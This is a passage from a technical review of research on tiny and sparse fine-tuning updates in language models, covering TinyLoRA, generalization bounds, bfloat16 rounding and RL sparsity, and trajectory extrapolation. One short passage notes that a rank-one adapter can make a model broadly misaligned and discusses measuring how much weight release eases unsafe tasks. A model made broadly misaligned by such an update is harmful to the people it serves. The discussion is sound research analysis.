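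TinyLoRA can still change nearly every entry of every matrix it adapts, but it only recombines the top two singular vectors on each side of the matrix. Each new singular vector is therefore either one of the originals or in the plane of the top two. In both cases, its cosine with some original vector is at least 0.7, so strong intruder dimensions cannot appear.

The main test used GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems with 7,500 training examples. With 13 trained parameters, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 91% after RL and 83% after SFT. With 120 parameters, the scores were 95% and 84%.

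It is unclear how much of this was improvement, because the paper gives two scores for the untrained model. The text gives 76%, which would make the gain from RL 15 points. The results table gives 88.2% for this model and 76.0% for the smaller 3B version. If 88.2% is the right baseline, RL with 13 parameters gained about three points, and SFT made the model worse. The table's baseline comes from an earlier paper, so differences in prompting or scoring might explain the discrepancy, but Morris and colleagues do not discuss it.

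Harder problems left more room for improvement. The table shows average accuracy on six maths tests after RL on a harder set of problems.

| Model | Untrained | 13 or 16 parameters | 196 or 252 parameters | All parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 32.7 | 37.1 | 45.0 | 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.3 | 50.1 | 53.2 | 55.2 |

With 13 parameters, the 7B model gained about two thirds as much as it did from full training, while the 3B model gained less than a third as much with 16. Morris and colleagues found the same trend on GSM8K, where larger models needed fewer trained parameters to reach 95% of their best performance, similar to the earlier results on intrinsic dimension. They suggest that models with trillions of parameters might learn many tasks with only a handful of trained parameters, but they tested nothing close to that size.

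The results also depend heavily on the model family. Llama models needed around ten times as many parameters as Qwen models to perform as well, and barely improved with fewer than five parameters. Morris and colleagues note that Qwen may have seen similar problems during pretraining. Thinking Machines used Llama for its main RL comparison for a similar reason.

*How Low Can You Go* (Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues, 2026) tested TinyLoRA on ten models. With four parameters, RL improved the base model Qwen2.5-7B by 6.9 points on a test of competition maths. The gain was 16.9 points with 256 parameters and 28.5 with an ordinary adapter of 81 million parameters. Llama3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B gained at most 1.9 points with four parameters or fewer. So tiny updates can work outside the original experiments, but the large gains seem to occur mostly in Qwen models.

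Kulkarni and colleagues found little improvement in Qwen's instruct models, even with ordinary adapters, possibly because they limited answers to 1,024 tokens. Morris and colleagues allowed about 3,000 when training on harder problems. If much of the benefit comes from learning to write longer solutions, a short limit would hide it.

Morris and colleagues suggest that SFT needs more parameters than training with a reward because SFT trains the model to reproduce every detail of an example answer, including irrelevant ones, whereas a reward separates useful features from noise. But the model did not write their SFT examples, so the source of the answers might matter more than the kind of feedback.

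Results from Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, favour this second explanation. They trained TinyLoRA models with on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own answers and a stronger model gives feedback on every token. In their maths experiments, this produced 10% higher rewards than RL after the same number of steps. A model can therefore learn well from detailed feedback through very small updates, at least when the feedback is on its own answers.

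With so few parameters, developers do not need gradients. Kulkarni and colleagues used Bayesian optimisation, which tries values of the parameters, fits a statistical model of the resulting accuracy and uses it to choose the next values. With up to four parameters, this did about as well as RL or better, using about 30% of the training compute. In principle, a developer could map how any measurable behaviour depends on one or two trained parameters, but with 13 parameters and ten values for each, a full map would need ten trillion tests.

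### What a short description guarantees

Thirteen bfloat16 numbers take up 208 bits, so with a fixed starting model and fixed random matrices, training can produce at most 2²⁰⁸ different models. That number is huge but still small enough to limit overfitting.

Consider a single model chosen before anyone sees the training problems. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that its accuracy on n independent problems exceeds its true accuracy by at least ε is no more than e^(−2nε²). The probability that this happens to any of 2ᵇ models is at most 2ᵇ times as large. Setting this total to δ and solving for ε gives

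ε = √[(b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

For 208 bits, 7,500 problems and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), ε is 0.099, so whichever of these models training produces, its accuracy on new problems should be at most about ten percentage points below its training accuracy. The guarantee does not depend on how far the parameters moved, how the developer found their values or whether training was linear.

The same formula is useless for ordinary adapters. Three million bfloat16 parameters take up 48 million bits, which makes ε about 47, but accuracies can differ by at most 1. Aghajanyan and colleagues proved a similar bound that grows with the square root of the ratio of intrinsic dimension to number of examples, but it leaves out the constants. For 207 bfloat16 numbers and the roughly 3,700 examples in the paraphrase task, the formula above gives a gap of 56 points, which is too large to be useful for a two-way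 choice.

Zhu and colleagues obtained useful bounds for Qwen3.5-4B by compressing the update further and using much more data. They trained a strong model with RL and an ordinary adapter, distilled it into a TinyLoRA model and then rounded each coefficient to one of five values. The bound depends only on the final update's description, so it holds however elaborate the search for that update was. With about 440,000 to 2.5 million training problems per domain, the guaranteed accuracies in maths, programming, general knowledge and database queries were 6 to 11 points below the measured accuracies and 9 to 51 points above the starting model's.

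A language model's answers are partly random, so the analysis also had to account for that randomness. It treats the random numbers used to generate an answer as part of the data. The prompt, the random numbers and the update then fully determine the answer, so the usual proof works. With 64 answers per problem, the extra uncertainty was negligible.

All these guarantees require the starting model and the random matrices to be independent of the training problems. If Qwen's pretraining data included GSM8K problems, the ten-point bound does not apply, because the starting model may already have memorised some of the answers. Ordinary tuning matters much less. For example, choosing the best of 1,000 training configurations adds only about ten bits to the description if the developer fixed the list beforehand.

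The bound also does not forecast how much a model will improve, because it limits only the gap between training and test accuracy, and the developer must train the model to learn its training accuracy. A held-out test would often give a tighter guarantee. With 1,000 new problems, the margin at 95% confidence is about four points, however large the update. The bound is more useful for explaining why a tiny update cannot badly overfit a large dataset.

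Finally, the bound applies only to new problems from the same distribution as the training problems. For the customer-service model in the earlier example, it could guarantee that the model is courteous to similar customers, but not that it manages a budget well. Zhu and colleagues can extend their bound to a different distribution if they have labelled examples from it, but this amounts to running an ordinary test on those examples.

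### How a short update can have a complicated effect

A short update can have a complicated effect because it can select among abilities that the starting model already has. Suppose a model's output is

f(x) = (1 − s)·g(x) + s·h(x)

where s is the only trained parameter, and g and h are two behaviours that pretraining has built into the model. Changing s from 0 to 1 takes a single bit and replaces g with h on every input. The output is also exactly linear in s. A developer can therefore calculate the effect on any particular input, but describing the effect on all inputs requires a description of both g and h, which could take billions of parameters.

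*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* makes this distinction exact. For a task T and a target score δ, it defines the task's complexity, C(T_δ), as the length of the shortest program that reaches the target. C(T_δ | θ) is the length of the shortest program that does so when it can also use a model with parameters θ. The difference,

I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ)

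is the amount of information that the model contains about the task. The superficial alignment hypothesis then says that there are many useful tasks for which C(T_δ) is large but C(T_δ | θ) is small. A short update tells us that the second quantity is small for the task in training. It does not tell us that the resulting behaviour is simple, or what the same update does on other tasks.

In the paper's experiments, a program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, was enough for the pretrained model Olmo3-32B to score 72.2% on GSM8K. Without adaptation, the study's three pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A 3,992-bit program raised Olmo3-7B's score on a standard measure of English-to-French translation quality from 22.6 to 34.4.

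The shortest programs generally consisted of compressed prompts, which don't change the weights. Longer ones contained compressed training examples, and the longest contained adapters. Training examples can describe an update because anyone with the starting model and the training code can use them to recreate it. The GSM8K dataset used in the experiments takes up about 30 million bits, while SmolLM3 has three billion parameters. Full fine-tuning on this data could change every parameter, yet the update could be described in about one bit per hundred parameters.

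These lengths are only upper bounds, because no algorithm can find the shortest program in general. They also leave out the code of standard software libraries. C(T_δ) without a model is especially hard to estimate, so the experiments do not measure how much information the models contain about each task.

The selection account fits the TinyLoRA results. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model may already have the knowledge it needs and only has to change its style, for instance by writing longer solutions. Wang and colleagues similarly suggest in *Tina* that RL quickly teaches the model a reasoning format and leaves most of its knowledge intact. Neither paper tests this explanation directly. The selection account would also help explain why training the same number of parameters improves Qwen more than Llama, since on this account the gain depends on what the model learned in pretraining.

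Developers might want to know which harmful abilities a short update could bring out. The task-complexity paper proposes using I(T_δ; θ) to measure how much easier an unsafe task becomes when a developer releases a model's weights. But developers have to specify the task before they can measure this, and an update can affect much more than the task its designer had in mind. Even a rank-one adapter can make a model broadly misaligned.

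## Sparse updates in reinforcement learning

A developer who trains an adapter limits in advance how many parameters can change. Ordinary RL lets every parameter change, yet most seem to end training with the values they started with. If RL really used only a small part of the network, a theory of RL might only need to describe that part.

### Unchanged parameters in published models

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared ten published models with their versions from before RL training and found that between 68.5% and 96.0% of the parameters were unchanged. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining into about 8,000 steps of RL, 86.0% were unchanged. SFT left only 6% to 15% unchanged in the models they checked. They define RL broadly to include direct preference optimisation (DPO), which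 trains on fixed pairs of better and worse answers.

The changes reached almost every weight matrix in similar proportion, so they were not confined to a few layers. On average, the update matrices had more than 99% of the maximum possible rank. A few directions could still account for most of the change, because exact rank counts even directions in which the weights barely changed.

Mukherjee and colleagues then tested whether training only the changed parameters could reproduce the results of full training. They ran the training once, noted which parameters had changed, went back to the starting model and repeated the run with all the other parameters frozen. With DPO, 94.0% of the weights in the retrained model matched those from the full run. With PRIME, an RL method that also rewards individual reasoning steps, 90.5% matched. The retrained models scored slightly higher than those from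 the full runs, by an average of 1.6 points on five tests for DPO and by 2.4 points on a maths test for PRIME.

The percentages overstate how closely the two models match. The researchers froze any parameter in the repeat that had not changed in the full run, so those parameters match automatically. If they make up about 80% of the total, as in similar published models, then about 70% of the parameters that were free to move matched under DPO, and just over half matched under PRIME. The models' similar scores are better evidence that training only the changed parameters was enough. But the researchers needed a full training run to identify those parameters, so they did not predict them in advance.

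Different runs also tend to change the same parameters. Two DPO runs that differed only in their random seed shared about 60% of their changed parameters, compared with 37% expected by chance. About 59% of the parameters changed in a DPO run also changed in a PRIME run that used a different seed and different data, compared with 23% expected by chance.

Mukherjee and colleagues think sparsity comes mainly from training on answers the model already finds likely (in-distribution data), because such answers require little change to the model. SFT on a model's own correct answers left 91.2% of parameters unchanged in one case and 69.4% in another, while DPO on unfamiliar answers left only about 7% unchanged. Removing the KL penalty from RL lowered sparsity only from 69.8% to 68.8%. Sparsity therefore seems to depend more on the source of the answers than on the algorithm, as forgetting did in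 the experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues. However, some of these comparisons use public models whose training settings also differed, and later work found that one setting, the learning rate, matters a great deal.

### Counting changes in a rounded format

Mukherjee and colleagues counted two values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Path Not Taken* that no fixed tolerance suits bfloat16, because the format's values are closer together near zero. With a tolerance of 0.00001, a weight that doubled from 0.000001 to 0.000002 would count as unchanged. Eurus-7b-kto has 96.0% of its parameters unchanged at that tolerance, but only 71.8% at 0.00000001.

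Zhu and colleagues instead count a weight as unchanged if it differs by at most 0.1% of its own size. Neighbouring bfloat16 values are always further apart than that, so a weight counts as unchanged only if its stored value is exactly the same. The table shows some of their results.

| Starting model | Trained model | Training | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | SFT | 2.8% |
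| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepScaleR-1.5B | RL on maths | 53.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | ProRL-v2 | RL on mixed tasks | 36.3% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT | SFT | 0.6% |
| Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT | Klear-Reasoner-8B | RL on maths and code | 69.5% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | UniReason-14B-SFT | SFT | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | UniReason-14B-RL | RL on maths | 68.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | UloRL-A3B | RL on maths | 91.7% |

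Across all the models tested, RL left 36% to 92% of the weights unchanged, while SFT left 0.6% to 18.8% unchanged. RL still changed fewer weights than SFT under the stricter count, but in several RL models more than half of the weights changed.

Klear-Reasoner was trained in two stages, SFT and then RL. The linear approximation that failed so badly for this model covered the SFT stage, which changed nearly every weight, while the 69.5% figure is for the RL stage. The failure is therefore not evidence that a sparse update can be far from linear.

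Zhu and colleagues also raised the learning rate in RL, and the sparsity largely disappeared. *RL's Razor* reports that training in a 32-bit format removes sparsity too. Together, these results suggest that many of the "unchanged" weights had received updates too small for bfloat16 to store.

### How rounding hides small steps

A typical RL program keeps two copies of each weight. The optimiser updates a 32-bit copy, and the model computes its answers with a copy rounded to bfloat16. Small updates add up in the 32-bit copy, but they do not affect the model's answers until the rounded value changes.

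In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) trained five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on maths problems. About 99% of the rounded weights stayed the same at each step, even though about 99% of the gradient's entries were non-zero.

As a rule of thumb, a weight w has to move by about |w|/256 before its rounded bfloat16 value changes. A weight of 0.02 therefore needs a change of about 0.00008. Adam's steps are usually about as large as the learning rate, which was 0.000003 in these runs, so the weight would have to take about 26 steps in one direction. The exact number depends on the spacing of bfloat16 values. Between 1/64 and 1/32, neighbouring values are about 0.00012 apart, so a weight that starts on one of them must move half that distance, or 0.00006, which takes about 20 steps.

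Most weights in these models are large enough for this to matter, with median magnitudes between 0.010 and 0.018. Developers also cannot simply raise the learning rate, because training became unstable above about 0.000005.

Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, tested the effect of rounding more directly by comparing the same training steps across number formats. In a model with 30 billion parameters, each step changed on average 99.5% of the 32-bit weights, but only 2.4% after rounding to FP16 (a 16-bit format with finer spacing than bfloat16), 0.6% after rounding to bfloat16 and 0.07% after rounding to an 8-bit format. In most of their tests on models with up to 671 billion parameters, at least 98% of the bfloat16 weights stayed the same at each step.

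These figures describe single steps. Over a whole run, different weights cross their rounding thresholds at different times, so the share that has changed can become much larger. How quickly this happens depends on whether successive steps move a weight in the same direction. If each step moved it up or down at random, it would typically be √n step lengths from its starting point after n steps. The weight of 0.02 would then need about 400 steps to change its stored value, instead of 20.

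Successive training steps appear to agree in direction much less in RL than in SFT. In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compared the latest gradient with a running average of earlier ones. The cosine between them was 0.997 in SFT and −0.007 in RL. This suggests that SFT pushes many weights steadily in one direction until their stored values change, while RL pushes them back and forth. RL could still have a weak but consistent push in one direction, because noise in individual gradients can bring the cosine close to zero.

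Miahi and Belilovsky used the rounding effect to reduce data transfer in RL. RL systems often run training and answer generation on separate machines, so the machines generating answers need regular copies of the latest weights. Sending only the rounded values that had changed cut each transfer for a 7-billion-parameter model from 14 gigabytes to about 108 megabytes, with no loss of information.

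### Whether the pretrained weights steer the updates

Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding alone cannot explain the pattern of changes, because RL tends to change the same weights. They compared five RL runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. In one layer, 55% to 60% of the weights that changed in either of two runs changed in both, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance. The changes formed stripes along the rows or columns of the weight matrices early in training, and these stripes persisted.

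One proposed explanation for sparse updates in RL is that three causes work together. RL changes the model's output probabilities only slightly at each step, the structure of the pretrained weights determines where the weights change, and rounding hides the smallest weight changes.

For the limit on each step, they use the local formula for KL. If a step changes KL by at most K, then approximately

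½ΔᵀFΔ ≤ K, and so ‖Δ‖ ≤ √(2K/μ)

where μ is the smallest curvature of F, the Fisher information, among the directions in which the step moves. With K = 0.00005 and μ = 1, the step can be no longer than 0.01. With μ = 0.0001, it can be as long as 1. The limit is therefore strict in directions that affect the outputs strongly and loose in those that barely affect them.

A standard theorem about singular vectors helps describe the role of the pretrained weights. It considers the k strongest patterns in a weight matrix, which are those with the largest singular values, and the gap between the kth singular value and the next largest. An update ΔW can rotate the space of these patterns by an angle whose sine is at most the spectral norm of ΔW divided by the gap. If the gap is 2 and the update has a spectral norm of 0.1, the rotation is less than 3 degrees.

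These bounds apply to any sufficiently small update, including one from SFT, so evidence that RL tends to move weights in particular directions has to come from experiments. When a 14-billion-parameter model was trained separately with SFT and RL to similar maths performance, RL changed the direction and strength of the main patterns less than SFT did. But the comparison does not correct for update size, and a smaller update would have the same effect whatever its direction.

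A more direct test involved rewriting the weights without changing what the model computes. In the attention layers, which move information between token positions, one matrix V produces signals and another matrix O reads them. For any rotation R,

(ORᵀ)(RV) = OV

so replacing V with RV and O with ORᵀ changes the individual weights but leaves the outputs the same. Zhu and colleagues did this in two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base. In one of the two, they also shuffled the attention heads, the parallel units that make up the layer. They then ran RL and compared the changed positions with those from an ordinary run. The overlap fell to about chance in the altered layers and stayed high in the others.

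The paper presents this as causal evidence that the geometry of the pretrained model influences which weights RL changes. The result shows that the pattern depends on the particular pretrained weights and not just on the architecture, but it is weaker evidence about why RL changes those weights. Shuffling the heads moves their weights to new positions. Unless the shuffle is undone before the comparison, which the paper does not describe, the overlap would fall even if RL made the same changes to the same heads. Rotation also makes some weights larger and others smaller, which affects which updates are lost to rounding.

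Differences in weight size alone could produce a good deal of overlap. Suppose that half the weights are small and each has a 65% chance of changing its stored value during a run, while the other half are large and each has a 10% chance. Two independent runs would share 58% of their changed positions, compared with 37.5% if every weight were equally likely to change. The 58% figure is close to the overlap that Mukherjee and colleagues found between seeds. Size is a less natural explanation for the stripes, unless whole rows and columns contain unusually small weights.

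Zhu and colleagues also tested their theory by freezing parts of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They rebuilt each weight matrix from its strongest patterns alone and called the largest half of the resulting entries principal weights, which they expected RL to avoid. Training only the principal weights increased the model's KL divergence from its starting point most slowly. Training the non-principal weights together with the smallest weights, about 70% of the total, tracked ordinary RL most closely and reached similar accuracy.

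This prediction is useful because it requires only the starting model. However, principal weights tend to be large, so rounding hides more of their steps. Both explanations predict slow progress, and repeating the experiment entirely in 32-bit arithmetic would help to distinguish them. The theory also correctly predicted that PiSSA, a type of adapter that trains the strongest patterns in each matrix, would have no clear advantage over an ordinary adapter in RL. PiSSA often became unstable at higher learning rates.

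Zhu and colleagues argue that precision amplifies sparsity but doesn't cause it, partly because the optimiser works in 32 bits. Miahi and Belilovsky treat rounding and small learning rates as the cause. The evidence favours Miahi and Belilovsky on why so few stored values change. The measurements by Hu and colleagues vary only the number format, and even with a 32-bit optimiser, a weight's stored value stays the same if the weight never leaves its rounding interval. But rounding can't explain why the same positions change in different runs unless something about the pretrained model makes those positions more likely to change. Zhu and colleagues are right that the pretrained model matters, though the important property might be little more than the size of each weight.

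### How few parameters RL needs

The sparsity and rank of RL updates also depend on the optimiser. In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee and colleagues replaced AdamW with plain gradient descent. On Qwen3-8B, plain gradient descent left 99.99% of parameters unchanged, compared with 91.3% for AdamW, and its average score on six tests was about the same (70.0% versus 69.5%). AdamW therefore changes hundreds of times more parameters than the task seems to require. The average rank of the updates was also lower with plain gradient descent, at 26% of the maximum compared with 88% for AdamW.

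Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, tried to identify the useful parameters before training. They used the diagonal entries of the Fisher information, where Fᵢ is the average of hᵢ² over the model's own answers and hᵢ is the rate at which an answer's log-probability changes with parameter i. The RL gradient gᵢ is the average of hᵢ multiplied by the reward, after subtracting the mean reward for each prompt. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits the average of a product, then gives

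|gᵢ| ≤ s·√Fᵢ

where s is the typical spread of rewards for the same prompt. A parameter with a small Fisher entry must therefore have a small expected gradient, whatever the reward.

With a right-or-wrong reward, s is at most 0.5. A similar bound holds for SFT, but there s depends on the probability the model assigns to the example answers. If that probability is 0.001, s is about 32. This fits the idea that familiar answers require smaller changes. But Adam largely cancels differences in gradient size, so the bound alone doesn't explain why updates made with Adam are sparse.

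The Fisher entries were still useful for choosing parameters. Zhang and colleagues computed them for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, then trained the model on maths problems, updating only the parameters with the largest entries. Training the top 0.1% achieved 85% of the gain from full training, and training the top 5% achieved 99%. Random sets of the same size did much worse. Fisher entries computed from the starting model therefore predict which parameters can support learning, although they do not predict what values those parameters will take.

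In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) found that RL could also work when the parameters to train were chosen at random. They trained a random 1% of the parameters in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on maths problems or a sorting task. In most cases, this matched or outperformed RL on all the parameters. They tried twenty random sets, and any two had almost no parameters in common. Performance fell sharply when they trained 0.01% of the parameters or fewer, and training collapsed more often than it did with all the parameters.

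The random sets needed a learning rate 100 times higher, and the linear approximation gives a possible reason. If every parameter contributes equally to a change in the output, then when only 1% of them are updated, each must move 100 times as far to produce the same change. The norm of this sparse update is then ten times that of the full update.

It is unclear why random sets did so much worse in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues. The learning rates, models and run lengths may all have contributed. But if training works with many different sets of parameters, the ones that change in an ordinary run are not the only ones that matter. The parameters that stay fixed also affect every answer, because the network still uses them and the effect of each change depends on their values.

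### Same positions, different directions

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity Curse*, found that update sparsity gradually fell during RL in models with one and four billion parameters. Mukherjee and colleagues had seen the same decline in a PRIME run, where sparsity seemed to level off at around 80%. The update sparsity measured in a published model therefore depends partly on when its developers stopped training.

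Wu and colleagues also compared the updates of models trained separately from the same starting model. In two maths models with seven billion parameters each, training had changed 14.3% and 23.3% of the parameters. The two models shared 11.5% of parameters as changed positions, compared with about 3.3% expected by chance. The two updates had opposite signs in almost half of these shared positions, about as expected by chance, and their cosine similarity was close to zero in nearly every layer. The percentages are approximate because Wu and colleagues used the fixed tolerance that Zhu and colleagues reject, which gives a sparsity of 77.4% for DeepScaleR instead of 53.8%.

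Near-orthogonality is common between RL runs but not universal. For DeepScaleR and the coding model DeepCoder, only about a tenth of the shared positions moved in opposite directions. Unless the opposing changes were unusually large, the two updates must have pointed in fairly similar directions.

Averaging the parameters of two RL models often made performance worse. The pair of seven-billion-parameter models scored 72.5% and 80.1% on a maths test, but the averaged model scored 63.0%, below the starting model's 71.5%. If the logits were exactly linear in the parameters, the averaged model's logits would be the average of the two trained models' logits. Averaged logits can give worse answers than either original, but a fall below the starting model would be surprising. Nguyen and colleagues found that several RL models were close to linear, but they tested each one only at its own trained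 parameters, so the approximation could still fail when two updates are combined.

RL updates change parameters in a regular pattern, which is encouraging for the argument from small changes because a theory could try to predict that pattern from the starting model. But predicting which parameters will change is much easier than predicting behaviour. Suppose an output rises by 1 for each unit increase in either of two parameters, and we know only that both parameters will move by one unit. The output could rise by 2, fall by 2 or stay the same, depending on the direction each parameter moves.

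A sparse update can still take many bits to describe. If RL changes 20% of the parameters in an eight-billion-parameter model, recording which ones changed takes up to 5.8 billion bits. If it changes only 0.01%, recording which ones can take about 12 million bits, while the entire smallest update in the main TinyLoRA experiment takes 208. Sparsity alone therefore does not provide the strong guarantees against overfitting that a short description does.

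Updates in different directions can still produce similar behaviour, at least on the training task. The twenty random sets used by Adewuyi and colleagues barely overlapped, so the updates were nearly orthogonal, yet almost all of them worked about as well as full training. The researchers tested these models only on maths problems and the sorting task, so we don't know whether the models would also behave alike on unrelated inputs.

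## Extrapolating post-training and pretraining runs

To predict an update from the starting model alone, a researcher has to work out which way each parameter will move. A developer who has already run the first part of post-training can measure this. If the parameters keep moving the same way, the developer can extrapolate their path instead of finishing the run. Developers also extrapolate pretraining, usually by fitting a curve to its loss, so we can ask whether pretraining or post-training is easier to forecast.

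### One direction per weight matrix

Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, kept only the strongest singular direction, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ, of the change that RL made to each weight matrix. They scaled it up to the norm of the whole change and added it to the starting model. On average, the resulting models had 99.17% of the accuracy of the fully trained ones.

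The abstract describes this as more than 99% of the performance gain, but the measure is a ratio of accuracies. If RL raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, a model with 99% of the final accuracy scores 79.2%, which is 92% of the gain. The result is still remarkable, given that it uses only one direction per matrix.

It seems to conflict with the finding by Mukherjee and colleagues that RL updates have nearly full rank. But in the RL update that Cai and colleagues measured, the strongest direction made up only 19.3% of the norm, or about 4% of the squared norm, so the update was not low-rank, even by the more forgiving measure of effective rank. Scaling made the strongest direction about five times as strong as in the trained model. Accuracy peaked at around 70% of that scaled strength, which is still between three and four times the original.

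Several weaker directions also improved reasoning when added alone. Many directions in the update seem to change the model's behaviour in the same way, so one of them can replace the rest if it is strengthened enough. The behaviour may also be fairly simple. When Cai and colleagues gave the starting model just the first 20 tokens of an answer from the one-direction model, it performed almost as well as the model with the full update.

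They repeated the test with other kinds of training. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems, as a share of the fully trained model's accuracy.

| Training | Average norm of update | Strongest direction's share of norm | Accuracy with strongest direction only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation on another model's answers | 21.24 | 12.6% | 1.5% |
| SFT | 10.75 | 7.7% | 2.5% |
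| On-policy distillation | 1.46 | 10.5% | 56.4% |
| DPO | 0.79 | 11.4% | 62.3% |
| RL | 0.01 | 19.3% | 100% |

The SFT result is much worse than leaving the model untrained. The same base model scored 62% on these problems after just 5% of an RL run, so reducing the SFT update to one direction must have broken the model. The SFT update was about a thousand times larger than the RL update, and so large a change in one direction could damage a model whatever the training method. Across the five rows, smaller updates always had better results. This is some evidence that small updates are simpler, but the rows also differ in their training data and, in one case, the base model.

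Cai and colleagues then used the strongest direction to forecast the rest of a run. They fitted a linear relationship between the vector u₁ at each checkpoint and the model's accuracy at that checkpoint, with an average R² of 0.914. For the forecast, they included the vector's length in the fit and solved for the vector corresponding to the target accuracy.

This R² relates the direction to accuracy, not to training time. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because the fitting method can freely weight the vector's thousands of entries to match far fewer checkpoints. With 40 checkpoints and 4,096 entries of pure noise, the same method would give an R² of about 0.99, so the performance of the extrapolated models is better evidence.

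Extrapolating from 40% of the way through a run, a 2.5-fold speed-up, reached 95% to 100% of the final average score on six tests, depending on the RL method. However, the model had already reached much of that score by the 40% mark. Extrapolation achieved 99% of the remaining improvement with one RL method, 66% with another and 47% with the third. From 10% of the way through, it achieved between a third and a half of the remaining improvement.

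The forecast may also use information that a developer would not have. The target is a relative accuracy of 1, and the paper defines relative accuracy by dividing by the fully trained model's score. If that definition applies here, the developer has to know the run's final score to predict its parameters.

The method also worked outside maths. Qwen3-4B-Base learned a simplified form of poker by playing against itself, and extrapolating from 60% of the run gave a win rate of 64% against another model, while the real run ended at 65%. On MATH-500, the extrapolated model scored 81% and the fully trained one 77%. Extrapolation gave a better score with less training, but as a forecast of the real run it was off by four points.

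### Straight paths through parameter space

Several papers from 2026 test more directly whether parameters move in straight lines. In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) fitted a line to each weight's value over the training steps. In their main RLVR run, more than 70% of the weights had an R² above 0.7. The typical R² stayed above 0.7 in all thirteen settings they tried, which included Qwen and Llama models with up to 32 billion parameters and several RL algorithms. For SFT on the same base model, the typical R² was about 0.4.

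Even a weight that wanders at random tends to end up some distance from where it began, so a straight-line fit to a random walk with no preferred direction has an average R² of about 0.44. The R² values for the RLVR weights are well above this baseline, which shows that they have a real drift. The values for the SFT weights are not well above it, but SFT could still be predictable, because a weight that moves quickly at first and then levels off fits a straight line badly even if its path is perfectly regular.

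The model's outputs also changed linearly. Wang and colleagues tracked the log-probabilities of tokens in a fixed set of answers and again found R² values concentrated near 0.8. Words such as "wait" and "but" became steadily more likely, while "earlier" and "alternatively" became less likely.

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, found an even tighter pattern by looking for one direction that describes the whole run. For each weight matrix, they fitted

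Wₜ ≈ W₀ + c(t)·V

where V is a fixed matrix and c(t) is a single number that changes over time. For most matrices, c(t) was almost exactly a straight line, with an R² above 0.98.

They call this a rank-1 trajectory, meaning that all the checkpoints lie close to one line through parameter space. This differs from the rank-one update of Cai and colleagues because the matrix V can itself have full rank. The checkpoints can therefore stay close to a line even when the update changes a matrix in thousands of independent directions.

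To make a forecast, Wei and colleagues estimated V and the slope of c(t) from the first 75 or 100 steps of a 500-step run. The table compares accuracy on maths problems like those used in training. The last column shows their results for Cai and colleagues' method, using the same number of steps.

| Model | Starting model | Full RL | Extrapolation along V | Method of Cai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
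| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 48.2% | 71.5% | 71.6% | 67.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 64.0% | 85.5% | 85.6% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 73.9% | 88.5% | 87.4% | 85.0% |

The match is impressive, though much of the improvement comes early in these runs. Extrapolating from the first 75 steps to just step 100 gave between 67% and 84% of the full gain. For the two smaller models, the 75-step window was the best of the four the researchers tried, so a developer who had to choose a window in advance might do a point or two worse.

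Longer forecasts could fail badly. Extrapolating Qwen3-8B-Base to step 1,000 gave an accuracy of 22.7% from 50 steps of training, far below the starting model, and 85.6% from 125 steps. For Qwen3-4B-Base, using more steps made the forecast for step 1,000 worse, with accuracy falling from 78.3% with 50 steps to 50.9% with 125. Wei and colleagues suggest that the main direction is more stable in some models than in others, and that developers could monitor how much it drifts.

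A curve can fit the early steps well and still forecast later ones badly. A cubic curve can always fit the observed steps at least as well as a straight line, but when the researchers used a cubic instead, accuracy at step 500 fell to 0.1%.

Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Low-rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration*, dispute that parameters follow a straight path during RLVR training. They fitted lines to the strongest directions in the first ten checkpoints of four models and used them to predict the next five. For more than half of the parameter updates, R² was below zero, which means the lines predicted those five checkpoints less accurately than their average would have.

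These results conflict less than they first appear to, because Wang and colleagues fitted their lines to checkpoints they already had, whereas Chen and colleagues tested the lines on new ones, which is harder. A window of five checkpoints is also short, so the drift within it may be small compared with the noise, and a forecast with the right long-term direction can still score below zero. Still, the result shows that developers should not expect to predict individual parameters accurately over short periods. Chen and colleagues instead use a trained predictor that allows curved paths, and report that it cuts training time by 37.5% without loss of performance.

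Less evidence exists about what extrapolation preserves beyond the training task. Wei and colleagues used five outside benchmarks, all of them maths competitions. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) reports that the rank-one component responsible for better mathematical reasoning does not maintain the model's other knowledge. A forecast along one direction could therefore predict the maths score accurately but be wrong about the model's other behaviour.

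### Why the path is straight

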